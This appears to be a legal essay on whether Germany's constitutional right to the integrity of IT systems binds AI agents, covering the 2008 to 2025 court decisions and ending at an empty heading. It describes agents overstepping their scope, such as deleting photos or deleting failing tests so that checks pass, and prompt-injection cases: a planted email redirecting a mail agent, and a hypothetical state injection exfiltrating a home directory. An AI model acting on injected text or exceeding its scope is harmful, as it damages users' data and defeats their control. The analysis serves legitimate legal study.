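# Whether a right to the integrity of one's own computing systems constrains AI agents

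## What AI agents do inside a computer, and what a right to its integrity means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks on a computer. People use agents to write software, sort mail, fill in forms and shop. To do this, the agent has to read, and often change, what is on someone's machine or in someone's account.

Several legal systems give people rights over their computers. German law is unusually explicit. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008) recognised a fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems (the IT-system right). The court was reviewing a law that let a domestic intelligence service secretly break into computers, so it did not have to consider software that a person lets in to tidy a hard disk. It is an open question whether such a right limits AI agents,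 either directly or through the ordinary laws that apply it between private parties. The answer depends on how agents work and on what "integrity" means.

### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model by itself only produces text, by computing a likely continuation of the text it is given. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, gives it a set of tools, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. The harness starts the conversation with instructions, usually hidden from the user, that list the tools and the exact format for calling each one.

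In Willison's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of marked text with the name of the weather tool and the city. The harness finds the tool call, runs the lookup and adds the tool result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the conversation. The model then writes its answer. It keeps no memory between these steps, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time. The conversation therefore becomes a record of what the agent did and read.

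The harness carries out every action, so the model never accesses the disk directly. This also lets a user or developer check tool calls before they run, allowing some and blocking others.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a kit that developers use to build agents on the company's Claude models, follows one short job. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code and the tests are small programs that check it. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the code file and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, so the model writes a closing message without calling another tool, and the loop ends. The job takes four turns, and a larger one can chain dozens of tool calls. Unless the developer sets a limit, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools.

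The user named a file and a result but did not mention running commands, opening a second file or rewriting the first. Any programmer would take those actions to be included. They are within the scope of the request, which is the set of actions and places that a user's instruction or permission covers. If the agent had also emptied a folder of old logs, that would have been a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and the user did not ask for. Deleting the three failing tests would be a more awkward case, because no test would fail any longer, but few users would accept that they had asked for this.

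How much damage a misreading can do depends on what the agent has access to. File tools let it open, create and change documents. The command line, which takes typed instructions to the operating system, lets it do nearly everything the logged-in user can do, including installing programs and erasing folders. Some agents receive screenshots and return mouse clicks and keystrokes, so they can operate programs that weren't designed for agents. Others hold account tokens, strings of characters that an online service accepts in place of a password. An agent with a token for a mailbox can delete every message in it without changing any files on the user's own machine. An agent working "inside a computer" is therefore often acting on several computers with different owners.

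The law also has to cope with the fact that the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return all reach the model as a single stream of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. If a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an unknown address, the agent may forward them.

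*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop the older attack by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC lists several defences for language models, including detectors and training models to prioritise genuine instructions, but observes that all of them try to impose this separation on a technology that inherently lacks it. The agency concludes that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated", in a passage quoted by the trade site ITPro in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. It advises engineers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. A successful injection changes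 only who chooses the actions, while the harness, the account and the permissions stay the same.

### Two meanings of integrity

Integrity is one of three standard goals in computer security. Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list it with confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means preserving the limits on who may see information, while integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. NIST's glossary entry *integrity* collects about two dozen definitions from official documents, most of which concern whether somebody altered or deleted data without authority. A companion entry, *system integrity*, applies the idea to a whole machine. The machine should perform its intended function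 unimpaired and free from unauthorized manipulation, "whether intentional or accidental". In this sense, an agent that ruins a settings file by mistake can breach integrity, as a virus can.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used the word "integrity" differently. It held that the state compromises a system's integrity when it gains access in a way that lets third parties use the system's "services, functions and storage contents". Access can therefore compromise integrity without changing anything in the system. The court called this access the critical technical step because it makes spying, monitoring and manipulation possible.

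An agent that reads everything and changes nothing brings out the difference. The kit that Anthropic documents allows for a read-only agent with three tools, which open files, find them by name and search their contents. Suppose a police investigator logs in to a laptop on which the owner has left remote access switched on, and sets such an agent to work. It goes through every letter, tax return and saved password and alters none of them. A security engineer would report a complete loss of confidentiality and find the integrity of the data intact. In the constitutional sense the integrity of the system was gone as soon as the investigator could use its contents, before the agent had opened the first file. (If the investigator had first needed to install spyware, the machine would have changed, and both senses would apply.)

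Jan-Christoph Wehage's *Das Grundrecht auf Gewährleistung der Vertraulichkeit und Integrität informationstechnischer Systeme*, a Göttingen doctoral thesis published in 2013, argues that the court borrowed its terms from engineering but uses them differently. Engineers treat the terms as targets and grade a system by how nearly it meets them, whereas the IT-system right protects whatever state of security the user has chosen to set up, good or bad. Wehage bases this reading partly on the court's verbs. Data must "remain" confidential and an intruder "touches" integrity, and one can only keep or touch what is already there. The reading is also supported by the judges' holding that it makes no difference whether a system is easy or hard to enter, which gives the owner of a laptop with a weak password the same right as anyone else.

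The contrast is slightly less sharp than this suggests, because engineers define integrity in different ways. Most of the definitions in NIST's collection concern change, but SEBoK's *Integrity (glossary)* (2025), from an online reference work on systems engineering, reproduces an international standard under which integrity includes preventing unauthorized access as well as modification.

Data can also lose their integrity in the security sense without that integrity clearly being breached in the constitutional sense. This can happen when an agent that the owner let in deletes the wrong folder, because no outsider need have gained any use of the system. A right built around intrusion is therefore a poor fit for accidents caused by agents the owner let in.

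### Why a right against the state does not simply bind a company

The IT-system right is primarily defensive, meaning that it forbids the state itself to interfere. Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, basic rights bind "the legislature, the executive and the judiciary" (English text on the legal database Legislationline). The list does not include companies. Similarly, the US Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies only to government officials and those acting as their agents (human agents, in this case), according to *Non-Governmental Searches* (Holtz, 1990).

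Even the state may interfere with a defensive right if it has a proper legal basis and the interference is proportionate. An interference is proportionate if it serves a legitimate purpose and helps to achieve it, if no milder measure would work as well, and if the burden on the person is not excessive given the reasons for it.

Private disputes are different because both sides hold rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) illustrates this. After a scuffle between football fans in Duisburg in 2006, the home club banned a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter from every stadium in Germany until June 2008, and kept the ban after prosecutors dropped their investigation. The supporter could have invoked a general freedom to do as he pleased if the state had imposed the ban, but not against the club, because it had property rights of its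 own. The judges wrote that fundamental rights "do not generally create direct obligations between private actors".

They do have an indirect effect, because they influence how courts interpret the law between private parties, especially where a statute uses broad or vague terms. Verfassungsblog's *Double-Layered Horizontal Effect* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Lüth* decision of 1958. In the football case, the court held that a club that opens its matches to everybody needs a factual reason to exclude one person and must in principle hear that person first. It upheld the ban because a well-founded fear of future trouble is reason enough. The court also named circumstances that can strengthen the effect, including an imbalance between the parties, the social importance of a service and the power of its provider. A dominant maker of phone software would seem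 to fit that description at least as well as a football club.

A duty of protection requires the state to guard a right against interference by private parties, for instance by making computer intrusion a crime. If a thief searches someone's laptop, the victim invokes this duty against the state and relies on the resulting statute against the thief.

European Union law contains an exception to the general picture. According to Verfassungsblog, the EU's Court of Justice has let people rely on a few rights in the EU's Charter directly against private parties. So far these are the rights to non-discrimination, paid leave and effective legal remedies, and they don't include any right over data or computers. For now, someone who objects to a company's agent must rely on a rule of ordinary law, such as a criminal statute, a contract term or a data protection rule, and can then argue that the court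 should interpret that rule in light of the fundamental right.

### Whose system, who acted, what was permitted

Whichever rule applies, much depends on three facts: whose system it is, who acted, and what was permitted.

The Federal Constitutional Court protects a user who regards the system as their own and can legitimately expect to control it, alone or with other authorised users. Ownership in the everyday sense therefore does not decide whose system it is. The test is easy to apply to a laptop at home, but harder to apply to an employer's laptop or a mailbox on a provider's server.

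A court cannot treat the agent as the one who acted. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities and that organisations stay responsible for what they do with personal information, even if they try to blame the software. The ICO concedes that developers and deployers lack full control over how an agent behaves. But they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to run. Outside data protection law, it can be less obvious whether the responsible party is the user who typed the request, the firm that built the agent, or a stranger who planted text for the agent to read.

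Permission is the hardest of the three to define. Authorization is permission to enter or act in a system, given by whoever is entitled to give it, and it has a scope. Some limits are clear, as in the ICO's example of an agent that may spend up to a certain sum and must ask before spending more. But people instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves most limits unstated. Authorized actions can also cause harm. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection agency, sorts the threats from agents by whether the data processing was authorized. It lists prompt injection under unauthorized processing, and careless access policies and excessive data retention under authorized processing.

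The answers differ across five situations in which an agent and somebody's system can come into conflict.

| Situation | Whose system | Who acted | What was permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own agent oversteps its scope: asked to free some disk space, it deletes family photos | The user's | The user's agent, on the user's request | Access to the disk, but not this deletion |
| A software maker builds an agent in: an update adds one that reads whatever is on the screen | The user's, running the maker's software | The maker | Whatever the user accepted, perhaps without noticing |
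| An attacker installs or hijacks an agent: a planted email redirects a mail assistant | The victim's | The attacker, through the agent | Nothing to the attacker, though a hijacked agent has real permissions |
| An agent enters someone else's system: a shopping agent logs in to a shop with a customer's account | The shop's | The customer, the agent's maker or both | The customer agreed; the shop may have refused |
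| The state uses an agent or its records: police search a phone with one, or demand its log | The user's, or that of the company storing the log | The state | What the constitution and statutes allow, often only with a judge's order |

The IT-system right applies directly, as a defensive right, only when the state acts. In all other cases it has to work through ordinary law. Real events can also fall under more than one row. For example, an employee's agent, hijacked by a planted email, may use the employee's token to copy files from the employer's cloud storage. The employee then gave the permission, the attacker chose the action, and the employer owns the system.

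## The 2008 German judgment that created the right

In December 2006 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia amended the law on its domestic intelligence service, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution. A new clause let the service secretly monitor the internet by ordinary means, such as opening websites in a browser, and secretly break into computers. Officers would exploit a security flaw in the target machine or install spyware on it. They could then follow what the owner was doing, copy the disk and operate the machine remotely. When the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the clause, it noted that no other German authority had an explicit power to carry out these "remote searches".

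Two constitutional complaints reached the court in 2007. One came from two people, a journalist and a member of the left-wing party Die Linke. The journalist, who also campaigned for data protection, helped run a website whose chat rooms attracted right-wing extremists among others. She kept information about the participants on a computer she used for both work and private life. The party member belonged to a regional branch that the intelligence service was monitoring. The other complaint came from two partners in a law firm and a freelancer who worked there. One partner represented asylum seekers, including a leading member of the PKK, a militant Kurdish organisation that the service was also monitoring. All five challenged the statute itself, not a particular search.

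### Why the older rights fell short

The Basic Law dates from 1949 and does not mention computers. The judges derived the new right from the general right of personality, which rests on the free development of the personality in Article 2(1) and human dignity in Article 1(1). The general right protects against threats to a person's development that no specific freedom covers, including threats from new technology. The court therefore had to show that the specific freedoms left a gap.

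The court began with the data a personal computer contains. The computer stores what its owner saves and also produces records the owner never asked for. An outsider who has both can work out the owner's habits, contacts and character. A network connection adds more data and gives outsiders a way in. Users cannot always detect an intruder, and the judges doubted that an average user could defend against one effectively.

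The privacy of telecommunications, in Article 10, covers messages on their way from one person to another. It protects both their content and their circumstances, including who contacted whom, when and how often, from unrestricted access by the state. The protection ends once a message has arrived in the recipient's own domain, where the recipient can take precautions. Article 10 therefore does not cover an email stored on a laptop after transmission, or a diary never sent to anyone. It also does not apply when officers watch how someone uses a machine or search its disk.

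Source surveillance falls between the two. The police install spyware on a device to capture messages before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The judges observed that the spyware, once installed, opens the whole system to spying, a far greater risk than a wiretap creates. They nevertheless held that Article 10 alone would govern the spyware if technical and legal safeguards strictly confined it to ongoing communications. The court gave up this exception in 2025.

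Article 13, which guarantees the inviolability of the home, protects a place. It also covers business premises, and it applies when the state uses devices to observe from outside what happens inside. A remote search, however, comes through the network, and the authority often neither knows nor cares where the machine is. If Article 13 were the only safeguard, a laptop would gain or lose protection as its owner carried it into or out of the home. The court went further and held that Article 13 does not cover data that officers extract by infiltrating a computer, even when the computer is inside a home.

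That left two existing forms of the general right of personality. The protection of the private sphere covers certain places and subjects, but much of what a computer reveals is not private in that sense. The right to informational self-determination is broader. It lets people decide, in principle, who may learn and use their personal data, however trivial. The court thought this right suited individual acts of data collection, whereas someone who gets into a whole system obtains an enormous store of revealing data at once and doesn't need to collect any more. This was the weakest step in the argument, and critics soon attacked it.

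### The three elements of the test

First, the system must be capable of holding personal data, on its own or through its network connections, in such quantity and variety that access to it would reveal essential parts of a person's life or even yield a comprehensive profile. Desktop and laptop computers qualify, as do mobile phones and electronic organisers that have a wide range of functions. A computer that its owner uses for business also qualifies, because patterns of use at work reveal personal traits too. Since the test concerns what a system can hold, a new laptop with an almost empty disk should pass it.

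The second element is the user's legitimate expectation of control over a system that they regard as their own. This limits both who can invoke the right and which systems it covers. If the intelligence service had broken into the journalist's computer, she could have invoked the IT-system right, but the chat participants whose details she stored on it could not. They would have had to rely on one of the older rights.

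The third element is interference. The court understood a breach of integrity as access that lets third parties use the system. The right also protects the confidentiality of the data, which can be breached without such access. The court's examples include a hardware keylogger, which records what someone types, and equipment that reads the radiation from a monitor. Neither needs a technical connection to the computer's data processing, but both interfere with the right because they capture what the system is processing.

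The test does not require secrecy. The judges wrote that the right protects "particularly" against covert access, and they used secrecy mainly to assess how serious an interference is.

### When the state may still break in

The state may interfere with the IT-system right to prevent danger or prosecute crime, but the North Rhine-Westphalian clause did not meet the conditions for doing so.

First, the clause was unclear. It applied the stricter conditions of a separate surveillance statute whenever a measure interfered with the privacy of telecommunications or was equivalent to such an interference in "nature and severity", but it gave no criteria for deciding when a measure was equivalent. Officers would have had to answer a constitutional question before they knew which rules applied, and citizens could not have predicted the answer.

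The judges also found the clause disproportionate. They accepted that remote searches had a legitimate purpose and could help achieve it, and they deferred to parliament's judgment that no milder means would work as well. But they held that the reasons for the searches did not justify such a heavy burden on the person. Spyware that runs for weeks captures passwords and short-lived data that a single copy of the disk would miss. It defeats encryption that people have set up to protect themselves. It also collects data about everyone the target communicates with, and it can damage the machine. Because the search is secret, the target cannot go to court beforehand or influence the investigation by how they behave.

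The court allowed so serious an interference only if facts indicate a specific danger to an exceptionally significant interest. Such interests are a person's life, limb and liberty, and public goods, such as essential infrastructure, whose loss would threaten the foundations of the state or of human existence. A danger is specific if it concerns an individual case, harm is likely within a foreseeable time, and the authorities can attribute the danger to particular people.

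The court then relaxed this slightly. The authorities do not yet have to show that the harm will probably occur soon, as long as specific facts indicate what kind of incident threatens, that it will happen within a foreseeable period, and who is involved. Evidence that two identified people were preparing an attack on a power station could be enough even if nobody yet knew the day, but general experience that a political scene tends towards violence could not. The law under review required only indications that officers could gather information about anti-constitutional activities.

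The service would normally need a judge's order as well. The target of a secret search cannot defend themselves, so someone neutral must review the plan beforehand. Parliament may give this task to another body only if it is as independent as a judge. In an emergency, the review may come afterwards. Even on the reading most favourable to the state government, the North Rhine-Westphalian law left the approval to a ministry.

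Finally, the statute must protect the core of private life, the innermost area of feelings, reflections and highly personal experience. No public interest, however strong, can justify intruding on it. This is hard to reconcile with software that copies files automatically, since nobody can tell whether a file is a diary until someone or something has read it. The court answered with a safeguard in two stages. The authority must avoid collecting such material as far as technology and investigative method allow. If it collects some anyway, it must find the material when it reviews the data, delete it without delay and make no use of it. (A suspect cannot gain immunity by deliberately mixing intimate remarks into the messages that the police are looking for.)

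The court declared the whole clause void on 27 February 2008, including the power to break into computing systems and the power to watch the internet. It struck down the power to watch the internet because in some cases this would have interfered with the privacy of telecommunications without adequate conditions.

### Data in the cloud

In 2009 the federal parliament gave the Federal Criminal Police Office its own powers of secret surveillance against international terrorism, including remote searches. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted these powers in principle and updated the IT-system right.

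By then people kept much of their personal data on other people's machines. The judges held that the right also covers personal data on external (cloud) servers if the person reasonably expects it to stay confidential. It also protects against officers tracking someone's movements on the web. Such an intrusion is as serious as an intrusion into the home.

This does not fit the 2008 test neatly, because hardly anyone controls a cloud provider's server the way they control a laptop. The 2016 judgment relies mainly on the expectation of confidentiality, which a customer can have about a rented folder without controlling the machine that stores it. The statute under review also let officers reach linked computers through the target's own device, so the judgment is clearest about police who enter the cloud through somebody's laptop. The 2025 decisions use a similar formula, under which access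 to a system endangers both the data stored there and the data "accessible from there".

In the press release *Constitutional complaints against investigatory powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office* (2016), the court objected that the federal law left most of the screening for intimate material to the police office's own staff. It required people independent of the security authorities to do the screening and make the decisions, though police experts could assist them. The court also restricted later use of the data. The police may normally use the results of an investigation as leads for other inquiries with the same purpose, but they may reuse data from a remote search only where a danger of the kind that justified the search exists again.

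Most of the provisions stayed in force, under conditions, until 30 June 2018, because their faults lay in the details and not in the powers themselves. Justices Eichberger and Schluckebier dissented. Eichberger thought parliament should have more room to assess terrorist dangers for itself.

### The spyware decisions of 24 June 2025

The court ruled on state spyware again in two decisions on the same day. *Trojaner I* concerned police work to prevent crime, and *Trojaner II* concerned criminal investigations.

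*Trojaner I* again came from North Rhine-Westphalia, where a 2018 police law allows both ordinary wiretapping and source surveillance. The complainants included people the police had noticed through their activism, including climate activism, and people in contact with groups that official reports class as extremist. The court rejected their complaint because it found the law's requirements sufficient. The police need a court order and either a present danger to life, limb or the security of the state, or a specific likelihood of a terrorist offence in the foreseeable future. The law remains fully in force.

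*Trojaner I*, a case note by Kemper (2026), explains that the court had previously tested source surveillance only against the privacy of telecommunications. It now also applies the IT-system right, even when the spyware records only ongoing messages, because the police have to infiltrate the device either way. On this view, source surveillance is a restricted form of remote search and no longer a technical variant of the wiretap.

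The same decision widened the privacy of telecommunications to cover data that travel to and from a cloud service, including automatic backups that involve no second person. Kemper quotes another commentator, Nicolas Ziegler, whose rule of thumb is that Article 10 protects when a system communicates and the IT-system right protects when the data are at rest. The IT-system right thus protects a photograph on a phone, and Article 10 protects it while a backup carries it to the provider. Such infiltrations are fairly rare. Kemper reports that in 2023 the authorities obtained 130 orders for them and carried out 68.

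*Trojaner II* had more effect. A German criminal-law reporter published this Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) decision as *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung* (2025). The complainants challenged three powers that an August 2017 law had added to the Code of Criminal Procedure. These let investigators use spyware to intercept ongoing communications, retrieve recent messages that remained on the device, or search the whole system.

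The court rated the interception of ongoing communications a "very serious" interference. It had taken a milder view in 2016, and changed its mind largely because so much data now leaves an ordinary device. Investigators receive the entire stream in readable form, including web browsing, fitness tracker readings and logins for banks and health services. If the phone makes a cloud backup during the surveillance, almost everything stored on it may reach them as communication.

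Such a serious measure is proportionate only for particularly serious crimes, so the court struck down both forms of source surveillance for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less, such as spreading the propaganda of unconstitutional organisations. The rest of the power remains in force. Offences with a maximum above five years always count as particularly serious. Whether those with a maximum of exactly five years count can depend on the interest at stake and how people commit the offence. The judges did not go through the list because the complainants had not argued the point offence by offence. heise online's *State Trojan ruling* reports that Werdermann, a lawyer from the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, doubts the ruling will change much. Suspected drug offences had been the main ground for such measures, and nobody outside the authorities knows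 which offences lead to source surveillance in practice.

The court found no substantive fault with remote searches of the whole system, because the law already limited them to particularly serious crimes and required an order from a panel of three judges. But the provision was unconstitutional on formal grounds because parliament had not named Article 10 as a right that this power restricts. The Basic Law requires parliament to name the article of any fundamental right that a statute restricts, so that legislators are aware of the restriction. The provision stays in force until parliament replaces it.

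The judges found that installing spyware always changes the machine, and that the investigators or their contractors can then delete, alter or create data, by accident or on purpose. Both findings matter beyond police work. The Code of Criminal Procedure already limits such side effects in source surveillance. The software may make only those changes that the data collection strictly requires, and it must undo them automatically at the end as far as possible. The investigators must log which tool they used, when they used it, and what lasting changes it made.

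The other finding is that an authority allowed to exploit unknown security flaws has a reason to keep quiet about them, which leaves everybody else's devices open to attack. The complainants argued that the state was breaching its duty of protection, but the court dismissed this part of the complaint as inadequately argued.

### Did Germany need a new right?

The legal scholars Gabriele Britz and Gerrit Hornung disputed the court's reasoning soon after the 2008 judgment. They argued that the right to informational self-determination already covers large collections of data as well as single items. If so, copying a whole disk would interfere with that right more severely than copying one letter, and the gap the court described would not exist.

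In *Trojaner II* the BVerfG accepted the criticism, citing both scholars, and abandoned its 2008 view to the extent that it differed. Informational self-determination applies to every collection of personal data, regardless of its size, sensitivity or place of storage. The court had long ago applied it when investigators seized all of a law firm's data. The judges also gave a practical reason: if this older right did not cover large collections, a revealing database on a system that nobody regards as their own might have no specific protection.

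The court nevertheless kept the newer right and gave it a different justification. Informational self-determination covers data on any machine or on paper. The IT-system right protects a particular system that someone uses as their own, much as Article 13 protects a home, and the interference begins with access, before anyone collects data. If investigators install spyware on Monday and copy the first file on Friday, they interfere with the IT-system right on Monday and with informational self-determination only on Friday. Where investigators use technical means to enter such a system and collect data from it, the IT-system right takes precedence.

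This defence is better than the original one because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary line between small and large amounts of data. It also accounts for manipulation. Someone who takes over a computer to switch it off or plant a file may learn nothing about its owner, so a right concerned only with data collection would offer little protection. Kemper notes that the 2025 decisions make this explicit, whereas some writers had treated integrity as only a means of keeping data confidential.

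The extra right changed the result in *Trojaner II*. If source surveillance captures the messages of someone whose own system the police have not entered, only Article 10 applies to that person, and a "serious" offence is enough to justify the interference. For the person whose phone carries the spyware, the offence must be "particularly serious". The court based this stricter requirement partly on the amount of data at stake and partly on the breach of the system's integrity.

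Voters in two Swiss cantons, Geneva in June 2023 and Neuchâtel in November 2024, added a right to "digital integrity" to their cantonal constitutions. Geneva's clause gives everyone this right, which includes rights to protection against abusive processing of data about their digital life, to security in the digital space, to a life offline and to be forgotten. The integrity protected is that of the person, like bodily integrity, rather than that of a machine. Claimants do not have to show that a particular system was theirs or that an intruder gained access to it, which makes the Swiss right broader than the German one but much less definite. The right to a life offline, for example, has no counterpart in the German test and might help someone whose local authority offered a service only through an app. The clauses can do less in disputes with companies, because Swiss private law and criminal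 law are largely federal.

### Applying the test to a coding agent

Suppose a software developer installs a coding agent on a laptop and asks it to repair a program. The agent runs under the developer's account and has access to the home directory, the folder that holds the user's files and settings. This folder contains the program, along with tax returns, photographs, the browser's saved logins and the keys to several servers. The model itself runs on the vendor's computers.

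The laptop clearly meets the first element. The home directory alone would reveal a good part of the developer's life, and the saved logins give access to data in the cloud.

If the developer bought the laptop and manages it themselves, they also meet the requirement of regarding the system as their own. This is less certain if an employer provided the laptop. Business use does not exclude the right, and the employee may share control with other authorised users, who could include an IT department. But if the employer can read every file and wipe the disk at will, the employee may not be able to expect much control.

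The access element is where the case becomes difficult. In purely technical terms the arrangement has something in common with an infiltration. A model on somebody else's servers chooses commands that run on the laptop, and the contents of the files that the agent opens travel to those servers. A third party can to that extent use the system's functions and stored contents, whether or not any employee of the company ever looks at them. (If the model ran on the laptop itself and sent nothing out, no third party would gain any use of the system, and this element would fail at once.)

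The developer let the agent in, so there is no unwanted access. The Federal Constitutional Court drew a similar distinction when it discussed Article 10 in the 2008 judgment. Officers interfere with the privacy of telecommunications if they enter a private chat room with a password they captured with a keylogger, but not if a participant voluntarily gave them the password. The court did not expressly apply this distinction to the IT-system right. But that right protects a user's self-determined control over a system, and a person who installs a tool and gives it access is exercising that control.

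Consent is harder to rely on when the agent goes beyond the job it was given. It may read tax returns while looking for a settings file, or delete photographs to make room. One could argue that the developer agreed to access only for a particular job, so anything beyond it is unwanted. The case law supports this only in part. The court located the danger in the moment when an outsider overcomes the technical barrier, and here the developer had already removed that barrier. But the judges have also made clear that the right protects against manipulation. None of the four decisions dealt with someone who was properly admitted and then went too far, so the question remains open.

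The agent's access is also largely not secret, since the developer knows the agent is there and can usually watch its commands and stop it. This would not defeat a claim by itself, because the right also covers open access, but it would make any interference less serious. The judges counted secrecy against the state because it deprives people of the chance to object in time, and the developer has that chance, at least while watching the screen.

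A direct claim would fail because no state actor is involved, even if the company had put the agent on the laptop without asking. The developer would instead have to rely on ordinary law and on the state's duty of protection.

The result would be very different if an intelligence service used the same agent. Suppose officers place a prompt injection in public code that they expect the developer to download, and the agent then sends the home directory to a server the service controls. The officers have exploited a vulnerability to gain secret and unwanted use of a system that the developer regards as their own, even though they installed no spyware. All the elements of the 2008 test are present. Before planting the prompt injection, the service would need a statute that meets the court's conditions, facts that point to a sufficiently grave danger, and normally a judge's order.

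## The 2021 German order: protection against private intruders

From 2008 on, the Federal Constitutional Court had mostly dealt with the limits on state intrusion into people's computers. In a case from Baden-Württemberg, it considered what the state must do to protect those computers from other intruders.

That state's police law lets officers infiltrate a device for source surveillance. Four individuals, an association, a cooperative and a partnership challenged the power. They objected only to infiltration through zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the maker of the hardware or software doesn't know about. Like the complainants in *Trojaner II* later, they feared that the police would keep such flaws secret, and they worried more about others getting in through the same flaws than about the police.

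In *IT security vulnerabilities*, an order of 8 June 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the principle behind the complaint but dismissed the complaint as inadmissible. It held that the IT-system right "obliges the state to help protect such systems from attacks by third parties". The court reasoned that people now depend on computers to exercise their freedoms and can hardly avoid the risks by giving computers up, so the state must do more than stay out of people's systems.

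The three organisations could also invoke the right, except to the extent that it rests on human dignity, which organisations do not have. The judges thought an organisation's need for protection resembled an individual's. But an organisation typically pursues a limited purpose, and courts must consider this when deciding how far the protection goes. A law firm could therefore invoke the right for its server, though perhaps not as fully as one of its partners could for a private laptop.

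### From a general mandate to a specific duty

A duty to "help protect" computers is too general to establish what any official must do. The court derived a more definite duty from three features of the case: the damage could be great, users could not protect themselves, and an authority knew of the flaw.

Someone who gets in through a security flaw can read the whole system, disrupt a business or extort money by threatening to destroy data. *State Handling of Zero-Day-Vulnerabilities and Spyware* (Wischmeyer and Friedl 2026), a legal opinion for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, gives an example of a state losing control of its attack tools. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen some from the US National Security Agency. Attackers soon used one of them in WannaCry, a ransomware campaign that disabled hundreds of thousands of computers and cost Britain's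 health service nearly £100 million.

Users can do little against this, since no update exists for a flaw that the maker has not heard of. An authority that knows of the flaw could end the danger by telling the maker, and the court tied the state's special obligation to this knowledge. (The complainants did not ask for officials to go looking for flaws.)

The resulting duty is procedural. Police may still exploit an unknown flaw, and nobody can demand that they report every flaw immediately. But the law must require the authority to assess, for each flaw, the risk that others will learn of it and how much the police would gain by using it. The authority must then report the flaw to the maker unless the interest in keeping it open outweighs the risks.

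### Why the complaint failed

A defensive right forbids a particular act, so a court can decide whether the state has committed it. Parliament can fulfil a duty of protection in many ways, and may weigh other interests in choosing among them. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. The court can order one specific measure only in special circumstances.

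This makes a complaint hard to write, because the complainants have to outline the relevant legislation as a whole and explain why it fails, not just point to a gap. The Baden-Württemberg complainants had overlooked a clause in the same police law that requires officers to protect the "method employed" from unauthorised use, which might cover the flaw itself. They had also not dealt adequately with data protection impact assessments, a state cybersecurity law or an official procedure for reporting security incidents. The judges expected them to address the cybersecurity law even though it came into force after the deadline for the complaint. They should also have gone to the administrative courts first, since no court had settled how these provisions fitted together.

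Wischmeyer and Friedl list four later decisions, two from 2022 and the two spyware decisions of June 2025, in which the court affirmed the duty and again found each complaint insufficiently argued. They still conclude that Germany is in breach, because the duty binds parliament even where the court will not enforce it and, in their analysis, no existing statute provides the balancing procedure that the court described.

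Their argument is persuasive for flaws that the state keeps secret, because there the court spelled out what the law must contain. The court has set no such requirements for AI agents, so a complainant would have to show that a specific duty exists and that existing law falls significantly short of it.

### Criminal law and the need for intent

Two offences in the Criminal Code cover much of what a human intruder does. Section 202a, on data espionage, punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to data meant for somebody else by overcoming the data's protection, even if they copy nothing. Section 303a, on data alteration, punishes anyone who "unlawfully deletes, suppresses, renders unusable or alters data", in the English version in *Base de Datos de Legislación*, a database run by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The German text in Lexmea's *§ 303a StGB* sets a maximum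 sentence of two years and makes attempts punishable too. The two offences roughly match the two halves of the IT-system right, although section 303a comes closer to integrity in the security sense.

Neither offence covers accidents. *Rechtsgrundlagen Cybercrime*, lecture slides from the Federal Criminal Police Office (Pistorius and Wetterau 2024), explains the general rule that a crime requires intent unless the statute expressly punishes negligence. Conditional intent, where the offender regards the result as possible and accepts it, is enough. A user who asks an agent to tidy a shared drive and is horrified when it erases a colleague's work has no such intent. A developer who releases an agent knowing that it sometimes deletes the wrong files comes closer to conditional intent, but is at most negligent if they seriously trust that a confirmation prompt will prevent the damage.

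The offender must also be a person. Teichmann (2026), in *Mittelbare Täterschaft durch kompromittierte Systeme*, examines who commits these offences when automated systems carry out the attack, as in botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and ransomware. German law recognises that a person can commit a crime "through another", but Teichmann reserves this category for human intermediaries, such as an employee deceived by the offender. He treats someone who uses a machine as committing the crime directly, with a tool. If this also holds for AI agents, an attacker who intended the result cannot shift the blame to the model that chose the individual commands.

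Parliament can widen or narrow these offences. BMJ (2024), a draft bill from the Federal Ministry of Justice, proposed to exempt security research. Probing a system would no longer be "unauthorised" if it was necessary to find a flaw and the researcher intended to tell the operator, the maker or the federal cybersecurity office. The same test would apply to data alteration. Whether a researcher could lawfully send an agent to probe someone else's server would therefore depend partly on what the researcher meant to do with the results.

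### How civil courts could use the right

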